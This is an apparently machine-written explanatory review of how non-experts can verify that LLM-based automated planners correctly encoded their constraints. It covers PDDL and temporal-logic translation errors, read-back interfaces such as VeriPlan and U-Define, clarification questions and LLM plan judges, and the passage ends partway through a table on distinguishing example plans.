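# How Non-Expert Users Check That an Automated Planner Understood Their Constraints

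## From a request to a plan, and how a constraint gets lost

An automated planner is an artificial intelligence program that finds a sequence of actions leading from a starting situation to a goal. Planners schedule production in factories, resources in hospitals and vehicles in transport fleets. For a long time they were tools for specialists, because users had to master a low-level planning language and describe the whole setting in it (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, *VeriPlan*, 2025).

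Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now let people use a planner without writing rules themselves. The user types what the plan must and must not do, and software turns these constraints into rules and the rules into a plan. Users usually cannot read the rules, so an incorrect one can stay in place until the plan is under way, or longer.

### The stages of a request

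Suppose a volunteer schedules one van for a charity and types, "Deliver each parcel before collecting the next, finish by five, and avoid the toll road if you can." The request becomes an encoding, the encoding becomes a plan, and a driver carries out the plan.

The encoding is the version of the constraints that the software works from. Many systems write it in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard notation. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) describes its two parts. A domain file lists the types of object and the possible actions, and a problem file lists the actual objects, the starting state and the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, which hold afterwards. For the van, the action "collect" might have the preconditions that the van is at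 the parcel's address and is empty, and the effect that the parcel is on board. Here, only the precondition that the van is empty enforces the volunteer's rule about delivering one parcel before collecting the next. Without it, the file would still describe a usable van, but the van could carry several parcels at once.

*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines a planning problem as P = (D, O, s₀, g), where D is the domain, O the set of objects, s₀ the starting state and g the goal. A plan is a list of actions. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) defines a plan as executable if each action is possible in the state the earlier actions produced, and as valid if it also ends in a goal state. Both definitions refer only to the encoding, so a plan that loads three parcels at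 once can be valid if the encoding permits it.

In this process, an LLM can either write the plan itself or write the encoding and leave the search to a conventional algorithm. Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) distinguish these uses in *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*. Jiang and colleagues compared the two approaches on 100 logistics problems. GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6, writing plans directly, succeeded on 42% and 56% respectively. A much smaller model that the researchers had trained to write PDDL, working with a search algorithm and its error messages, succeeded on 78%.

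Even when an LLM writes the plan directly, the request must be encoded before a program can check the plan against it. In VeriPlan, an LLM writes the plan, a separate component extracts rules from the same prompt, and a model checker compares the two. A model checker is a program that tests whether every possible run of a formally described plan obeys a formula. Both approaches therefore translate the volunteer's words, and a constraint can get lost in that translation.

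### Obeying the encoding and matching the user's meaning

A plan must obey the encoding, and the encoding must match what the user meant. A computer can check the first requirement because the plan and the encoding are both formal objects. *LexiCon* (2025), a benchmark of planning problems with constraints in ordinary language, includes a plan that ignores a rule about putting a purple box in the top-right room. A verifier can reject that plan without human help.

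No such test exists for whether the encoding matches what the user meant, because that meaning isn't recorded anywhere. In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) writes of computer programs that "there is no oracle for specification correctness other than the user", and the same applies to planners. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) also rules out any formal guarantee while the intention exists only in the user's mind. Lahiri's example is a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One person wants 1, 2, 3, 4, while another wants 1, 3, 4, with every copy of the repeated number removed. A program can be proved correct for either reading, but the proof doesn't show which one the user meant.

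*End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) tests software that turns a sentence into a logical formula and then builds a controller for a small two-wheeled vehicle that moves among coloured regions. When the sentences read like instructions to a robot, Claude Opus 4.7 produced the right formula 48% of the time. Among the correct formulas that the software could handle, it built a controller for 97%, and all of those controllers followed their formulas. Because the method guarantees that a controller follows the formula it was built from, a controller built from a wrong formula would follow that formula just as reliably.

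### "Always", "eventually" and "until"

The formulas in that experiment belong to linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language for rules about order and time. An LTL formula is true or false of a trace, which is a sequence of events such as one possible run of the van's day. Three operators do most of the work, here with ¬ for "not":

- **Always** (□, or G for "globally"). The formula □ ¬toll means that at every moment of the day the van is off the toll road.
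- **Eventually** (◇, or F for "finally"). The formula ◇ deliver_A means that at some moment, early or late, the van delivers parcel A.
- **Until** (U). The formula ¬collect_B U deliver_A means that the van does not collect parcel B before the moment it delivers parcel A, and that this delivery does take place.

The volunteer did not say which parcel goes first, so the rule needs a combination of operators: □ (onboard_A → (¬collect_B U deliver_A)), and the same for every other pair. Whenever parcel A is on board, the van collects nothing else until it has delivered A. The formula ◇ deliver_A ∧ ◇ deliver_B requires only that the van deliver each parcel eventually. A van that collects everything in the morning and delivers everything in the afternoon satisfies it but breaks the volunteer's rule.

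LTL describes the order of moments but not how much time passes between them. Expressing "finish by five" therefore requires either an outside signal that it is after five, as in □ (after_five → finished), or a richer language that includes times. Showing the volunteer any of these formulas would not help much, since people outside the field find the notation hard to learn.

### How the van request goes wrong

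A constraint is misread when its encoding differs from what the user meant or is missing altogether. Some misreadings concern strictness. A hard constraint is a condition that the plan must never break, and a soft constraint is a preference that it may break. In *U-Define* (Lee, 2026), users are asked to classify each rule they type as hard or soft. In the van request, the deadline is presumably hard and the toll-road constraint is soft.

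| Misreading | Encoding in the van example | When the plan shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | No deadline | On a day when the work runs past five |
| Wrong time order | "Deliver each parcel eventually" | When the van collects a parcel with another still on board |
| Wrong scope or object | "Last collection by five" | When the last delivery falls after five |
| Wrong strictness | "Never use the toll road" | When the detour makes the plan late, oddly long or impossible |
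| Not expressible | A road map that does not mark tolls | When the route takes the toll road for no good reason |
| Never stated | Nothing about the frozen food that has to go first | When someone who knows about the frozen food reads the plan |

*OptArgus* (2026) gives a more detailed list of errors in LLM-written optimisation models, with separate entries for a missing constraint, a misunderstood "each" or "some", a rule attached to the wrong item, and constraints that are too weak or too strong.

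The right-hand column of the table depends on the day. A misreading changes the plan only if the constraint is binding, meaning that it rules out the plan the software would otherwise have chosen. With three parcels for neighbouring streets, the van is back by twenty to four, so the plan is the same with or without the deadline. The volunteer reasonably approves it, and perhaps the next ten plans too. The missing deadline first affects the plan in the week before Christmas, when there are more parcels to deliver.

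*Beyond Objective Equivalence* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this failure "silent constraint omission" and describes it in LLM-written code for routing delivery vehicles, a problem closely related to the van example. In its illustration, the code lacks the rule that forbids routes that loop among customers without passing through the depot. The lowest-cost solution to the test case happens to contain no such loop, so the faulty code returns the same cost as the correct code and passes a test that compares costs. Such a test can also miss an unwanted extra rule. In an example from *ORGEval* (2025), a model of a car factory wrongly caps total output at 40. Demand is also limited to 40 cars, so the correct and faulty models both give an output of 40 cars and the same revenue.

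Luo and colleagues test for omitted constraints by inserting a solution that breaks exactly one rule and checking whether the code accepts it. They can do this because experts had already written correct code for each type of problem. On their 700 routing problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced correct answers for 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 65%. They left a constraint-by-constraint check of those answers to future work, so the 95% may include some silent omissions.

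Rules that are too strict tend to be easier to notice, because they can leave the planner with no valid plan. For example, one constraint that Huang and colleagues added to a block-stacking puzzle makes it unsolvable by forbidding stacks of more than one block at any point. A volunteer whose software reports "no plan found" has a reason to ask why. A rule that is only slightly too strict produces a long route instead, which the volunteer could easily blame on the roads.

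A constraint the user never stated is the hardest to catch with a check that starts from the request, because the encoding matches the user's words perfectly. Only a concrete plan, or a question nobody had thought to ask before, is likely to remind the volunteer of the frozen food.

It is unclear how often, in everyday use, a misread constraint doesn't show in the plan. Huang and colleagues checked 20 outputs for plans that were correct only by luck, despite a wrong encoding, and found none. But the sample was small, and they had matched each constraint by hand with a representative problem, which doesn't happen on an ordinary delivery day.

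### How well current models translate

Results range from about half right to nearly perfect, depending mostly on what the models have to translate. All the models below now have successors, so the figures probably understate how well the best systems do at the end of 2026.

Balyo and colleagues collected 90 goals for planners, most of them for video game testing, from employees of their company. People with no experience of PDDL wrote more than half of the goals, without seeing the domain files. By design, half of the goals can be expressed in the given domain and half cannot. The inexpressible goals include a time limit ("harvest 10000 resources within 20 minutes of gameplay") and a rule about order ("perform 3 headshots in a row"), similar to what the van volunteer typed. The researchers prompted each model to say when a goal could not be expressed. Six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic,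 all released in 2025, handled between 92% and 96% of the goals correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest.

In two to four of 45 cases, each model wrote a formal goal for a wish that the domain cannot express. These are the errors that should worry users, because the planner then plans for a different goal and the user sees no sign of a problem. An earlier version of the prompt produced many more of them, and Balyo and colleagues reduced the number by adding examples of why a goal might be inexpressible. A system without such examples may do considerably worse. The researchers did not check whether the models' explanations for refusing were any good.

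Goals describe where a plan should end. Rules about what happens along the way are harder. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, took 15 requirements from real software documents, ran six models five times on each, and judged the 450 formulas by hand. Accuracy on a single attempt ran from 63% for GPT-5 mini to 83% for GPT-5.2. Their count of errors, in which one formula can appear more than once, lines up well with the van list:

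- 32 formulas lacked part of the requirement.
- 29 defined a basic event or condition badly.
- 23 could come out true when the requirement was broken.
- 18 lacked an expected time operator.

One requirement permitted a manual override except under two conditions. Only 17% of attempts got it right. The models typically wrote "if neither condition holds, override is permitted", which does not forbid an override when one of them does hold. The equivalent rule for the van would be "if it is before five, the van may be out", which a van still out at seven does not break.

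Bayat and colleagues tested much more complicated material, 5,900 sentences paired with 1,475 formulas. Claude Opus 4.7 translated 68% to 69% correctly and GPT-5.5 63% to 67%, depending on whether the prompt included worked examples. The formulas were randomly generated, some with time operators nested nine deep, and volunteers won't type requests like that. The accuracy figures are therefore less useful here than the finding that accuracy fell as the logical structure grew more complex, while sentence length had little consistent effect. A short request can still be hard to translate. For example, "deliver each parcel before collecting the next" already puts one time operator inside another.

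Constraints also cause errors when the rest of the task is easy. Huang and colleagues took standard planning puzzles and added one constraint to each, averaging about 16 words. The share of correct plans often halved, whether the LLM wrote the plan or the encoding. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model they tried, lost around 30%. Part of the difficulty comes from the planning languages. PDDL3, a version of PDDL with special syntax for constraints, has no direct way to express a rule such as "if you move the red block you must move the yellow block immediately after". The models also made more syntax errors in PDDL3 than in ordinary PDDL.

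On simple, precisely worded problems, the newest models translate far more accurately than figures still being cited suggest. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that models get the meaning right for only 24.8% to 34.2% of problems on Planetarium, a benchmark for translation into PDDL, although over 96% of their output is well formed. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on problems from the same benchmark, with up to three attempts each. GPT-5.5's output matched the meaning of the reference on 93% to 98% of the problems, and Claude Opus 4.7's matched on all of them. As Rosa and colleagues acknowledge, the descriptions in these benchmarks are fairly formal. They are also much closer to PDDL than the volunteer's sentence.

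### Why a valid, solvable encoding can still be wrong

Software usually checks whether an encoding is well formed and whether a planner can find a plan for it. Those checks catch some omissions. Jiang and colleagues describe a delivery problem whose encoding leaves out the road between two places. The truck cannot move, so the planner fails, and the failure points to the missing fact.

Leaving out a constraint has the opposite effect, because every plan that obeys three rules also obeys any two of them. Deleting a rule can therefore add permitted plans but never remove any. If the van problem had a solution with the deadline, it still has one without it. Checking that a problem is solvable therefore cannot reveal a dropped constraint, and a system that keeps revising its encoding until it finds a plan has no safeguard against deleting a constraint in the process.

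In some measurements, many formulas pass automatic checks but don't match the intended meaning. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) presents a specialised translator into LTL. Of the formulas the translator produced, 86.2% were well formed, possible to satisfy and not trivially true, which is about as much as a program can check without knowing the intended meaning. Only 27.8% were equivalent to the intended formula.

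With stronger models the gap narrows on simple problems and is difficult to measure on harder ones. In one of the Planetarium runs by Rosa and colleagues, all 59 encodings that GPT-5.5 completed passed the automatic checks, but 4 differed in meaning from the reference. On problems with durations and quantities, which are more like the van's deadline, the same model passed the checks on 97% to 98% and reproduced the reference on 7% to 13%. Counting every mismatch as an error would overstate the errors, possibly by a lot, because the comparison requires the same objects, facts and optimisation target, and a different encoding can be just as faithful. Revision did not reliably help. In one set of runs with the older GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the share of accepted encodings from 40% to 42% but lowered the share that matched the reference from 67% to 57%.

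All these studies could count errors because they had a correct answer to compare against. Bayat and colleagues, for instance, started with formulas and derived the sentences from them. The volunteer has only an intention, with no reference file to check the encoding against. Another LLM could compare the request with the encoding, and Rosa and colleagues included such a critic among their checks. They reviewed 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. In the other 11, the critic had rejected eight faithful encodings and accepted three unfaithful ones.

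## Confirming the rules and checking the plan against them

Only the user knows what a constraint was supposed to mean, so an obvious check is to show the user a read-back, which restates the encoding in ordinary language, and ask whether it is right. Read-backs are central to two planning tools from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, VeriPlan (Lee and colleagues, 2025) and U-Define (Lee and a largely overlapping team, 2026). In both, the user approves a list of rules and a model checker then tests the plan against them.

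### VeriPlan, step by step

The VeriPlan paper uses the example of a family counsellor who must escort three relatives, one at a time, from a hospital waiting room to a counselling room. One of the three can't be left alone with either of the others, as in the river-crossing puzzle of the wolf, the goat and the cabbage.

The counsellor types the whole request as one prompt. GPT-4 drafts a plan from it, while a "rule translator", also built on GPT-4, works on the constraints:

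1. It extracts each constraint and assigns it to a category in a template, such as fixed times, sequences or conditional rules.
2. It writes a formula in linear temporal logic, following the template's examples for that category.
3. It rewrites the formula for PRISM, the model checker.
4. It turns the result back into English and shows it to the counsellor next to a checkbox.

The counsellor ticks the rules that look right and can ask for a new translation of any that don't. VeriPlan uses only the ticked rules. A slider for each one then sets how strictly it applies, up to 100%.

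PRISM cannot read an English plan, so GPT-4 translates the plan into PRISM's language as well. PRISM checks each state of the plan and lists the rules it breaks. The counsellor and GPT-4 both get the list, and GPT-4 revises the plan, for up to three attempts in all. After that, the counsellor can change the rules or the sliders and try again. In the user study, a suggested plan gave one participant the idea that solves this puzzle, which is to bring someone back to the waiting room.

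### From percentages to "hard" and "soft"

VeriPlan gives the model checker a sample of the rules, and the lower a rule's slider is set, the less likely the rule is to be in the sample, though a 50% setting looks as if it lets the rule bend halfway. If the van volunteer sets the toll-road rule to 50%, some checks will include it and others won't, so the same plan could get two different reports. Four of the 12 participants in Lee and colleagues' study said they could not tell what a given percentage did. Six used the sliders for emphasis, turning up the rules that GPT-4 kept overlooking.

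U-Define drops the percentages and asks the user to label each constraint as hard or soft. Lee bases this on evidence that people struggle to assign exact weights but readily say whether something is a "must" or a "should". The user types the constraints one at a time, in any wording. A small language model (LLaMA 7B, further trained on pairs of sentences and formulas) translates the hard ones without a template. The read-back works much as before, but the user corrects a wrong rule by deleting and retyping it. U-Define then generates three candidate plans and puts the one that breaks the fewest hard constraints first.

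GPT-4 rates each plan from one to five stars for how well it fits the soft constraints, with an explanation, and uses no logical formulas. This suits preferences such as "Keep a relaxing pace", which has no obvious formula and can be satisfied to a degree, whereas a model checker only shows whether a rule holds. The rating is also quick, while a model check in the study took about three minutes.

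U-Define decides how to check a constraint by how strict it is, but parts of a soft constraint can still be checked exactly. "Avoid the toll road if you can" is soft, yet a model checker could report exactly whether the route uses the toll road. Only whether the detour is worth it is a matter of judgement. U-Define gives the volunteer a language model's assessment of both.

### What the user studies measured

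Each team recruited 12 people through university mailing lists and had each person try the full system and three reduced versions in random order. The VeriPlan participants worked on two of three tasks: the counsellor's puzzle, cooking a dinner, or scheduling a week. The U-Define participants worked on one: a family trip, a wedding, or a dinner party. After each version, participants filled in seven-point questionnaires on how useful and satisfying it was, its ease of use or usability, and how well they thought the language model had performed. The U-Define team also counted how many rounds of corrections people made to their constraints.

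| Full system compared with | Ratings significantly higher for the full system | Rounds of corrections |
|---|---|---|
| VeriPlan without sliders | Usefulness | Not compared |
| VeriPlan without the rule translator | Performance, usefulness, satisfaction | Not compared |
| A plain language model (VeriPlan study) | Performance, usefulness, satisfaction | Not compared |
| U-Define with soft constraints only | None | Fewer with the full system |
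| U-Define with hard constraints only | Usefulness, satisfaction | More with the full system |
| U-Define with neither | Performance, usefulness, satisfaction | Fewer with the full system |

People seem to like confirming their rules. All 12 VeriPlan participants said that checking and adjusting the translations gave them a sense of control, and the extra features did not make either system significantly harder to use. With so few participants, though, the comparisons that found no difference are weak evidence that there was none. The benefit of the sliders only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

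Neither the VeriPlan study nor the U-Define study measured whether users caught misread constraints. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites VeriPlan's 12-person study as showing that model checking improved the quality of users' planning, but the participants rated that quality themselves. A user who approved a wrong rule without noticing could still have given top marks. The number of corrections is also hard to interpret, because fewer corrections may mean that there were fewer errors, that users overlooked more of them, or that correcting them was a nuisance. People made few changes in the hard-only version of U-Define, which Lee attributes to the three-minute wait and the all-or-nothing rules.

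The interviews show that participants noticed some errors. Five people gave up on the version of VeriPlan without the rule translator after at most two attempts, because the system got their rules wrong and they couldn't fix them. Six of the 12 U-Define participants were frustrated that the system had misinterpreted a hard rule or failed to report that a plan broke one. One called a single rule that the system kept failing to check "a deal breaker". The number of errors that participants didn't mention is unknown, and finding it would require planting errors.

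Lee also had six professionals use U-Define on planning tasks from their own work. Three worked in university administration, and the others were an accountant, a construction superintendent and an interior designer. The study did not compare U-Define with reduced versions, so it gives little evidence of which feature helped, but it shows more about what real constraints look like. Many of the professionals' rules did not fit the logic, among them a budget of $3,500, "at least one faculty speaker" and a permit that takes a month to get. The professionals rated the system's performance lower than the everyday users had, which Lee thinks is probably because U-Define could not fully check such rules. All six also found it hard to recall and enter all their rules, since they follow many of them without thinking.

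### Similar text, different meaning

Lee reports an "accuracy" of 83.12% for translating rules into logic and 97.4% for translating plans into PRISM's language. Both numbers are averages of text similarity. The team translated each item by hand as a reference and computed the Levenshtein distance between the reference and the system's output. This distance is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. The test covered 36 hard constraints typed by participants and three plans with 55 steps in total. Lee cautions that each reference is one reasonable human translation and not necessarily the correct one.

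Text similarity can rank a wrong formula above a right one. For example, if the van must never use the toll road, the reference formula might be `G(!on_toll_road)`, where `!` means "not". If a translator writes F in place of G, the formula requires only that the van be off the toll road at some moment, so being parked at the depot in the morning satisfies it. Only one of the 16 characters has changed, so the wrong formula is 94% similar to the reference (one minus the edit distance divided by the length). Another translator might write `!F(on_toll_road)`, which says that the van is never on the toll road. This is equivalent to the reference but differs from it by three single-character edits, so it is only 81% similar.

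The errors that the team sorted by hand are more informative. None were in the time operators. Four translations dropped a logical connective such as "and", four added unnecessary words to the name of an event, and there were 13 cases of a wrong name. Lee treats the wrong names as small differences in phrasing that a later version could fix, raising the average similarity to 94.32%.

Wrong names still matter until someone fixes them, because a model checker matches names exactly. One formula contained `mom_external_battery_charger` where the reference had `mom_takes_battery_charger`. If the plan uses one name and the formula the other, the rule refers to an event that never happens in the plan. Unless the software rejects the unknown name, a rule requiring the event will fail every plan, and the user will soon wonder why, but a rule forbidding the event will pass every plan. *NeuroNL2LTL*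 found that mismatched and invented names were the main reason GPT-4o, a much older model than today's best, produced the intended formula in only 8% to 15% of cases. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) argues that published scores for translators are inflated because most tests don't require them to match names to a new setting.

Small models like the one in U-Define can write well-formed formulas that are wrong. In *LTLGuard* (2026), a system built around small models, Mistral-7B wrote well-formed formulas 92.8% of the time but formulas equivalent to the expected one only 38.5% of the time. That test used different sentences, so the result doesn't carry over to U-Define, but it shows why a reader can't infer from 83.12% how many of the 36 rules were right.

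One of the four lost connectives belonged to a participant's rule that the cook must get at least one snack during the cooking. The correct formula, `F(cooking_active & snack_given)`, requires a moment when cooking is under way and the cook gets a snack. U-Define produced `F(snack_given)`, which only requires the cook to get a snack at some point. Suppose the cook eats a snack at three and cooks from four to six without another. The correct formula is false for this plan, but U-Define's formula is true. As with the van's missing deadline, the error stays hidden until a plan breaks the rule, here by putting the snack at the wrong time.

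### A dinner party on the wrong day

The table of examples in the VeriPlan paper pairs English sentences with formulas, and some of the pairs don't match. For a dinner party on Wednesday at 6 p.m., Lee and colleagues give this formula:

G (Wednesday ∧ 6:00PM) → F dinnerParty

The most charitable reading puts brackets around everything after the G. The formula then means that at every moment of the week, if it is Wednesday at six, a dinner party takes place at that moment or later. Suppose the week's only dinner party is on Friday at eight. At every moment other than Wednesday at six, the "if" part is false, so the rule holds automatically. On Wednesday at six, the party on Friday satisfies the F, so the rule holds then too, and a plan with no party on Wednesday would pass. Removing the F repairs the rule, since the party must then be happening on Wednesday at six.

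Under the usual conventions of the notation, the formula is even weaker. The G covers only the first pair of brackets, so the rule applies only if every moment of the week is Wednesday at six. That is impossible, so the formula is true of any week, including one with no party.

The row about collecting children from school at four every weekday shows the same pattern. Even on the more charitable reading, a single pick-up late on Friday evening satisfies the rule for all five days. Another sentence lists things that happen after dinner is cooked, but its formula requires each of them to happen without specifying the order.

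These may be errors in the printed table that did not affect the software. But GPT-4 follows the template's examples when it writes formulas, so a mistake in an example could be repeated in every rule of the same kind. And if specialists in temporal logic can publish a formula that lets the party move to Friday, showing formulas to a lay user won't help much.

### How a read-back fails

The dinner-party row is close to what a user of such a system might see. The English sentence matches the request, so the user has no reason to suspect that the formula behind it differs from what they asked for.

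Even a faithful read-back can fail if it repeats the user's ambiguous words. "Finish by five" could mean that the last delivery happens by five or that the van is back at the depot by then. A volunteer who reads "The van must finish by five" will approve it whichever meaning was encoded. One of the professionals in Lee's study found that U-Define had interpreted "one year" as twelve months, when in a university it meant the nine-month academic year. A restatement that also said "one year" would not have revealed this. A useful read-back has to spell out what the encoding adds to the request, for instance "By 5 p.m. the van is parked at the depot and every parcel is delivered."

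Users can also miss errors in the formula because a language model usually writes the English restatement, and the restatement may not match the formula. Fang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ClarifySTL*, had two people with experience in temporal logic compare formulas with the English descriptions that five language models wrote for them. Depending on the model, 91% to 95% of the descriptions kept the formula's overall meaning. Even at 95%, a list of ten rules has about a 40% chance of containing at least one unfaithful description, if the errors are independent. A model that sees the original request as well as the formula might do worse, because it could restate the request instead of the formula.

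An ordinary program could avoid this by replacing each operator with a fixed phrase. On the more charitable reading, the dinner-party rule would become "At every moment, if it is Wednesday at six, then at that moment or later there is a dinner party." The words "or later" reveal the error, but users would have to read the clumsy sentence closely to notice it, and they probably wouldn't if it were the tenth in a row.

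Some errors barely change the wording. In one requirement that Newcomb and Ochoa tested, the models often reversed the "if-then". For the van, this would turn "If the van is late, it takes the toll road" into "If the van takes the toll road, it is late." In an example from *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025), GPT-4o treated "unless" as a simple "not", when the word meant that a rule applied until some condition arose. A user has to compare the two sentences word by word to see such a change.

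Omissions are even harder to spot, because the list has no entry for a missing rule. If the volunteer's deadline were lost, the read-back would show two correct rules about parcels and toll roads, and the volunteer would be right to tick both. This is more likely in VeriPlan than in U-Define. VeriPlan's language model has to find the constraints in a paragraph of text and may overlook one, and a rule is also lost if the user forgets to tick its box. In U-Define the user enters each constraint separately, so a whole rule is less likely to be lost, though part of one still can be, as "during the cooking" was.

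### Comparing the list with the request

A better way for the volunteer to find omissions is to start from the original request and cross out each phrase that a rule on the list covers. The list has rules for "deliver each parcel before collecting the next" and for the toll road, so only "finish by five" is left. A volunteer who starts from the list instead will find a matching phrase in the request for every rule and won't notice that the deadline is missing.

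Lee suggests that future systems show the original text, the formula and the restatement side by side, and link each of the user's phrases to the part of the formula that represents it. Lee also proposes marking any part of a rule that the logic can't express, so that users know what the model checker did not prove. The user studies did not test these suggestions.

Simple automatic comparisons can help catch wrong numbers. *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026) lists failures to look for when a language model advises shoppers, including omitting a constraint, giving it the wrong value, and confusing hard constraints with soft ones. To find wrong values, its program compares the numbers in the shopper's request with those in the model's own list of hard constraints. The same check on the van request would catch a deadline of six instead of five, but it would miss the error in "last collection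 by five", which attaches the right number to the wrong event.

In general, comparing lists shows whether each phrase has a rule, but not whether the rule is right. It also cannot reveal the frozen food, because the volunteer never mentioned it.

### Asking before translating

Another remedy is to ask about unclear wording before writing the final formula. ClarifySTL does this for signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can express deadlines directly because it includes clock times and measured values. ClarifySTL looks for vague requirements, which lack something the formula needs, such as a number, a time or a condition, and for ambiguous ones, which have several plausible meanings.

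When a sentence is vague, a trained detector identifies what is missing and a language model asks the user for it. To find ambiguity, ClarifySTL has a language model translate the same sentence several times, turns each candidate formula back into English, and compares the results. If they disagree, it asks the user a question. For "finish by five", some candidates might require the last delivery by five and others the return to the depot, so ClarifySTL would ask the volunteer to choose.

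The paper's own example shows how an answer can still get lost. The requirement concerns two sensor readings: between seconds 10 and 150, if the first reading exceeds 0.2, the second will decrease for the next 30 seconds. Fang and colleagues have the system ask how large the decrease should be (0.5) and when the 30 seconds begin (when the first reading first exceeds 0.2). Both questions are sensible. The final formula is:

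F[10,150] (x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30] (x₂ < 0.5)

The numbers in square brackets are seconds, counted from when the formula applies. Here both parts apply from second 0 because the G part is outside the F part. If the first reading rises above 0.2 at second 100, the user wants a rule for seconds 100 to 130, but the formula restricts seconds 0 to 30. It also requires the second reading to stay below 0.5, which is different from decreasing by 0.5. The encoding is wrong even though the user answered correctly, so clarifying the request doesn't remove the need to check the result.

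ClarifySTL improves translation overall. On two benchmarks, its formulas gave the same result as the reference formula on 83% and 85% of sample traces, against 70% and 74% for the best earlier system. On the vague and ambiguous requirements, human evaluators judged 92% to 98% of its final formulas correct. But the ten people who answered its questions were graduate students and researchers with at least three years' experience of signal temporal logic. A volunteer with a van may not understand the questions, or may answer them differently.

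The questions also take time. On one benchmark, ClarifySTL needed an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement, which would mean about eleven for a request with three constraints of similar difficulty. The method also finds an ambiguity only if the candidate formulas disagree, so it misses any misreading they all share. A system can also show the user a concrete day on which two readings differ, instead of asking about the difference in words.

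### What a pass means

Even if the rules are right, a model checker still needs a formal version of the plan. In VeriPlan and U-Define, a language model writes that version, so a "pass" means that the translated plan obeys the translated rules.

In Lee's test of plan translation, GPT-4 recorded the step of dicing tomatoes and basil as mixing instead of chopping. Suppose a rule says the cook must mix the meatball ingredients before browning the meatballs, and the system tracks mixing with a single variable. A plan that dices the tomatoes, browns the meatballs and only then mixes the ingredients breaks the rule, but it would pass because the dicing was recorded as mixing. The same error could also fail a plan that follows a rule requiring chopping before cooking, because the chopping was never recorded.

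*Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (Ramani, Tawosi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this extra translation reduces accuracy. A language model translated plans and their goals for a model checker. The plans came from PlanBench, a benchmark that records which plans are valid. About 7% of GPT-5's translations produced no usable verdict, and 95.9% of the rest gave the correct verdict. When GPT-5 read the plans and judged them directly, 99.6% of its verdicts were correct. GPT-4o, an older model, fell from 80% correct when judging directly to 52% when translating.

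Most of GPT-5's errors with the model checker were rejections of valid plans, and over 99% of the plans that passed were valid. But PlanBench problems spell out the conditions and effects of every action, and the only rule to check is that the plan eventually reaches its goal. Ramani and colleagues also found that some translations passed without fully reflecting what the original plan was meant to do. Everyday requests leave more room for such gaps. A conventional search algorithm avoids this problem because its plans are already formal, so only the user's constraints need translating.

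### What language-model judges miss

Language-model judges do less well on messier plans than GPT-5's PlanBench score might suggest, which is a reason not to give them the whole job. *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents* (Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four language models found faults in 100 recorded household tasks, where people had marked the unnecessary, contradictory and missing steps. In a single pass, the judges found 68% to 80% of the faults. When a second model revised the plan and the judge checked it again, the range widened to 62% to 90%.

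*Toward Safe LLM Agents* summarises these results as up to 90% of errors found and up to 100% of flags correct, but no judge achieved both. The combination that found 90% was wrong about a fifth of the steps it flagged, and the judge whose flags were all correct found only 62% to 68% of errors. The judges were good at finding obvious contradictions, such as switching off a microwave that was never on. They tended to miss problems that depend on steps far apart, such as picking up an object long before using it. Constraints on the sequence of a whole day's deliveries also depend on steps far apart.

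Asking a judge several times doesn't necessarily help, as *trajectory-judge* (2026) found with small models that review the work of AI agents. A majority vote among three attempts by the same judge missed 42 invented statements in agents' final replies, and for 32 of them, none of the attempts raised an objection. Even when a single objection was enough to flag a run, the judge caught only 36% of these faults. A still smaller judge flagged every sound run as faulty.

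Judges seem to do better with one clear constraint at a time. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested them on 500 constraints, each with one answer written to satisfy it and one written to violate it, and concluded that they were reliable enough to grade the rest of its benchmark. All the judges were better at recognising violations than compliance. The test likely favours the judges, because answers written to break a rule probably break it more plainly than a planner's mistakes do.

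How a system presents the verdict also matters. One participant in Lee's study was puzzled that a plan could get five stars and still break hard rules, because they took the stars as a grade for the whole plan when they covered only the soft constraints. Five participants said the judge's explanations read like opinions or were too wordy to act on, and both groups of users preferred the model checker's plain list of broken rules. In the toll road example, the volunteer would learn more from a line reading "uses the toll road between stops 4 and 5" than from a star rating.

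## Judging example plans that separate two readings

A system can avoid some of the trouble with wording by showing the volunteer a possible plan for the van's day and asking whether it would be acceptable. A program can check the plan directly against the formula, so no language model has to restate the formula in English. Choosing the plan is difficult because most sensible plans obey several readings of the request.

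### Why approving one plan settles nothing

Take the rule "deliver each parcel before collecting the next", with two parcels, A and B. The intended reading is

□ (onboard_A → (¬collect_B U deliver_A)) ∧ □ (onboard_B → (¬collect_A U deliver_B))

and the misreading, which requires only that each parcel arrive at some point, is

◇ deliver_A ∧ ◇ deliver_B

Suppose the system shows the plan "collect A, deliver A, collect B, deliver B". The van delivers A before it collects anything else, and it collects nothing while B is on board, so the plan satisfies the intended formula. It also satisfies the misreading, because both deliveries happen. The volunteer approves the plan, but the approval gives the system no information about which reading is right.

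Once A is on board, the van must not collect B until it has delivered A. The plan "collect A, collect B, deliver A, deliver B" breaks this rule, so the intended formula is false. The misreading is true because both parcels still arrive. This plan is a distinguishing example, meaning a trace that one reading allows and another forbids.

| Plan | Intended rule | Misreading | A "yes" rules out | A "no" rules out |
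|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect A, deliver A, collect B, deliver B | True | True | Neither | Both |
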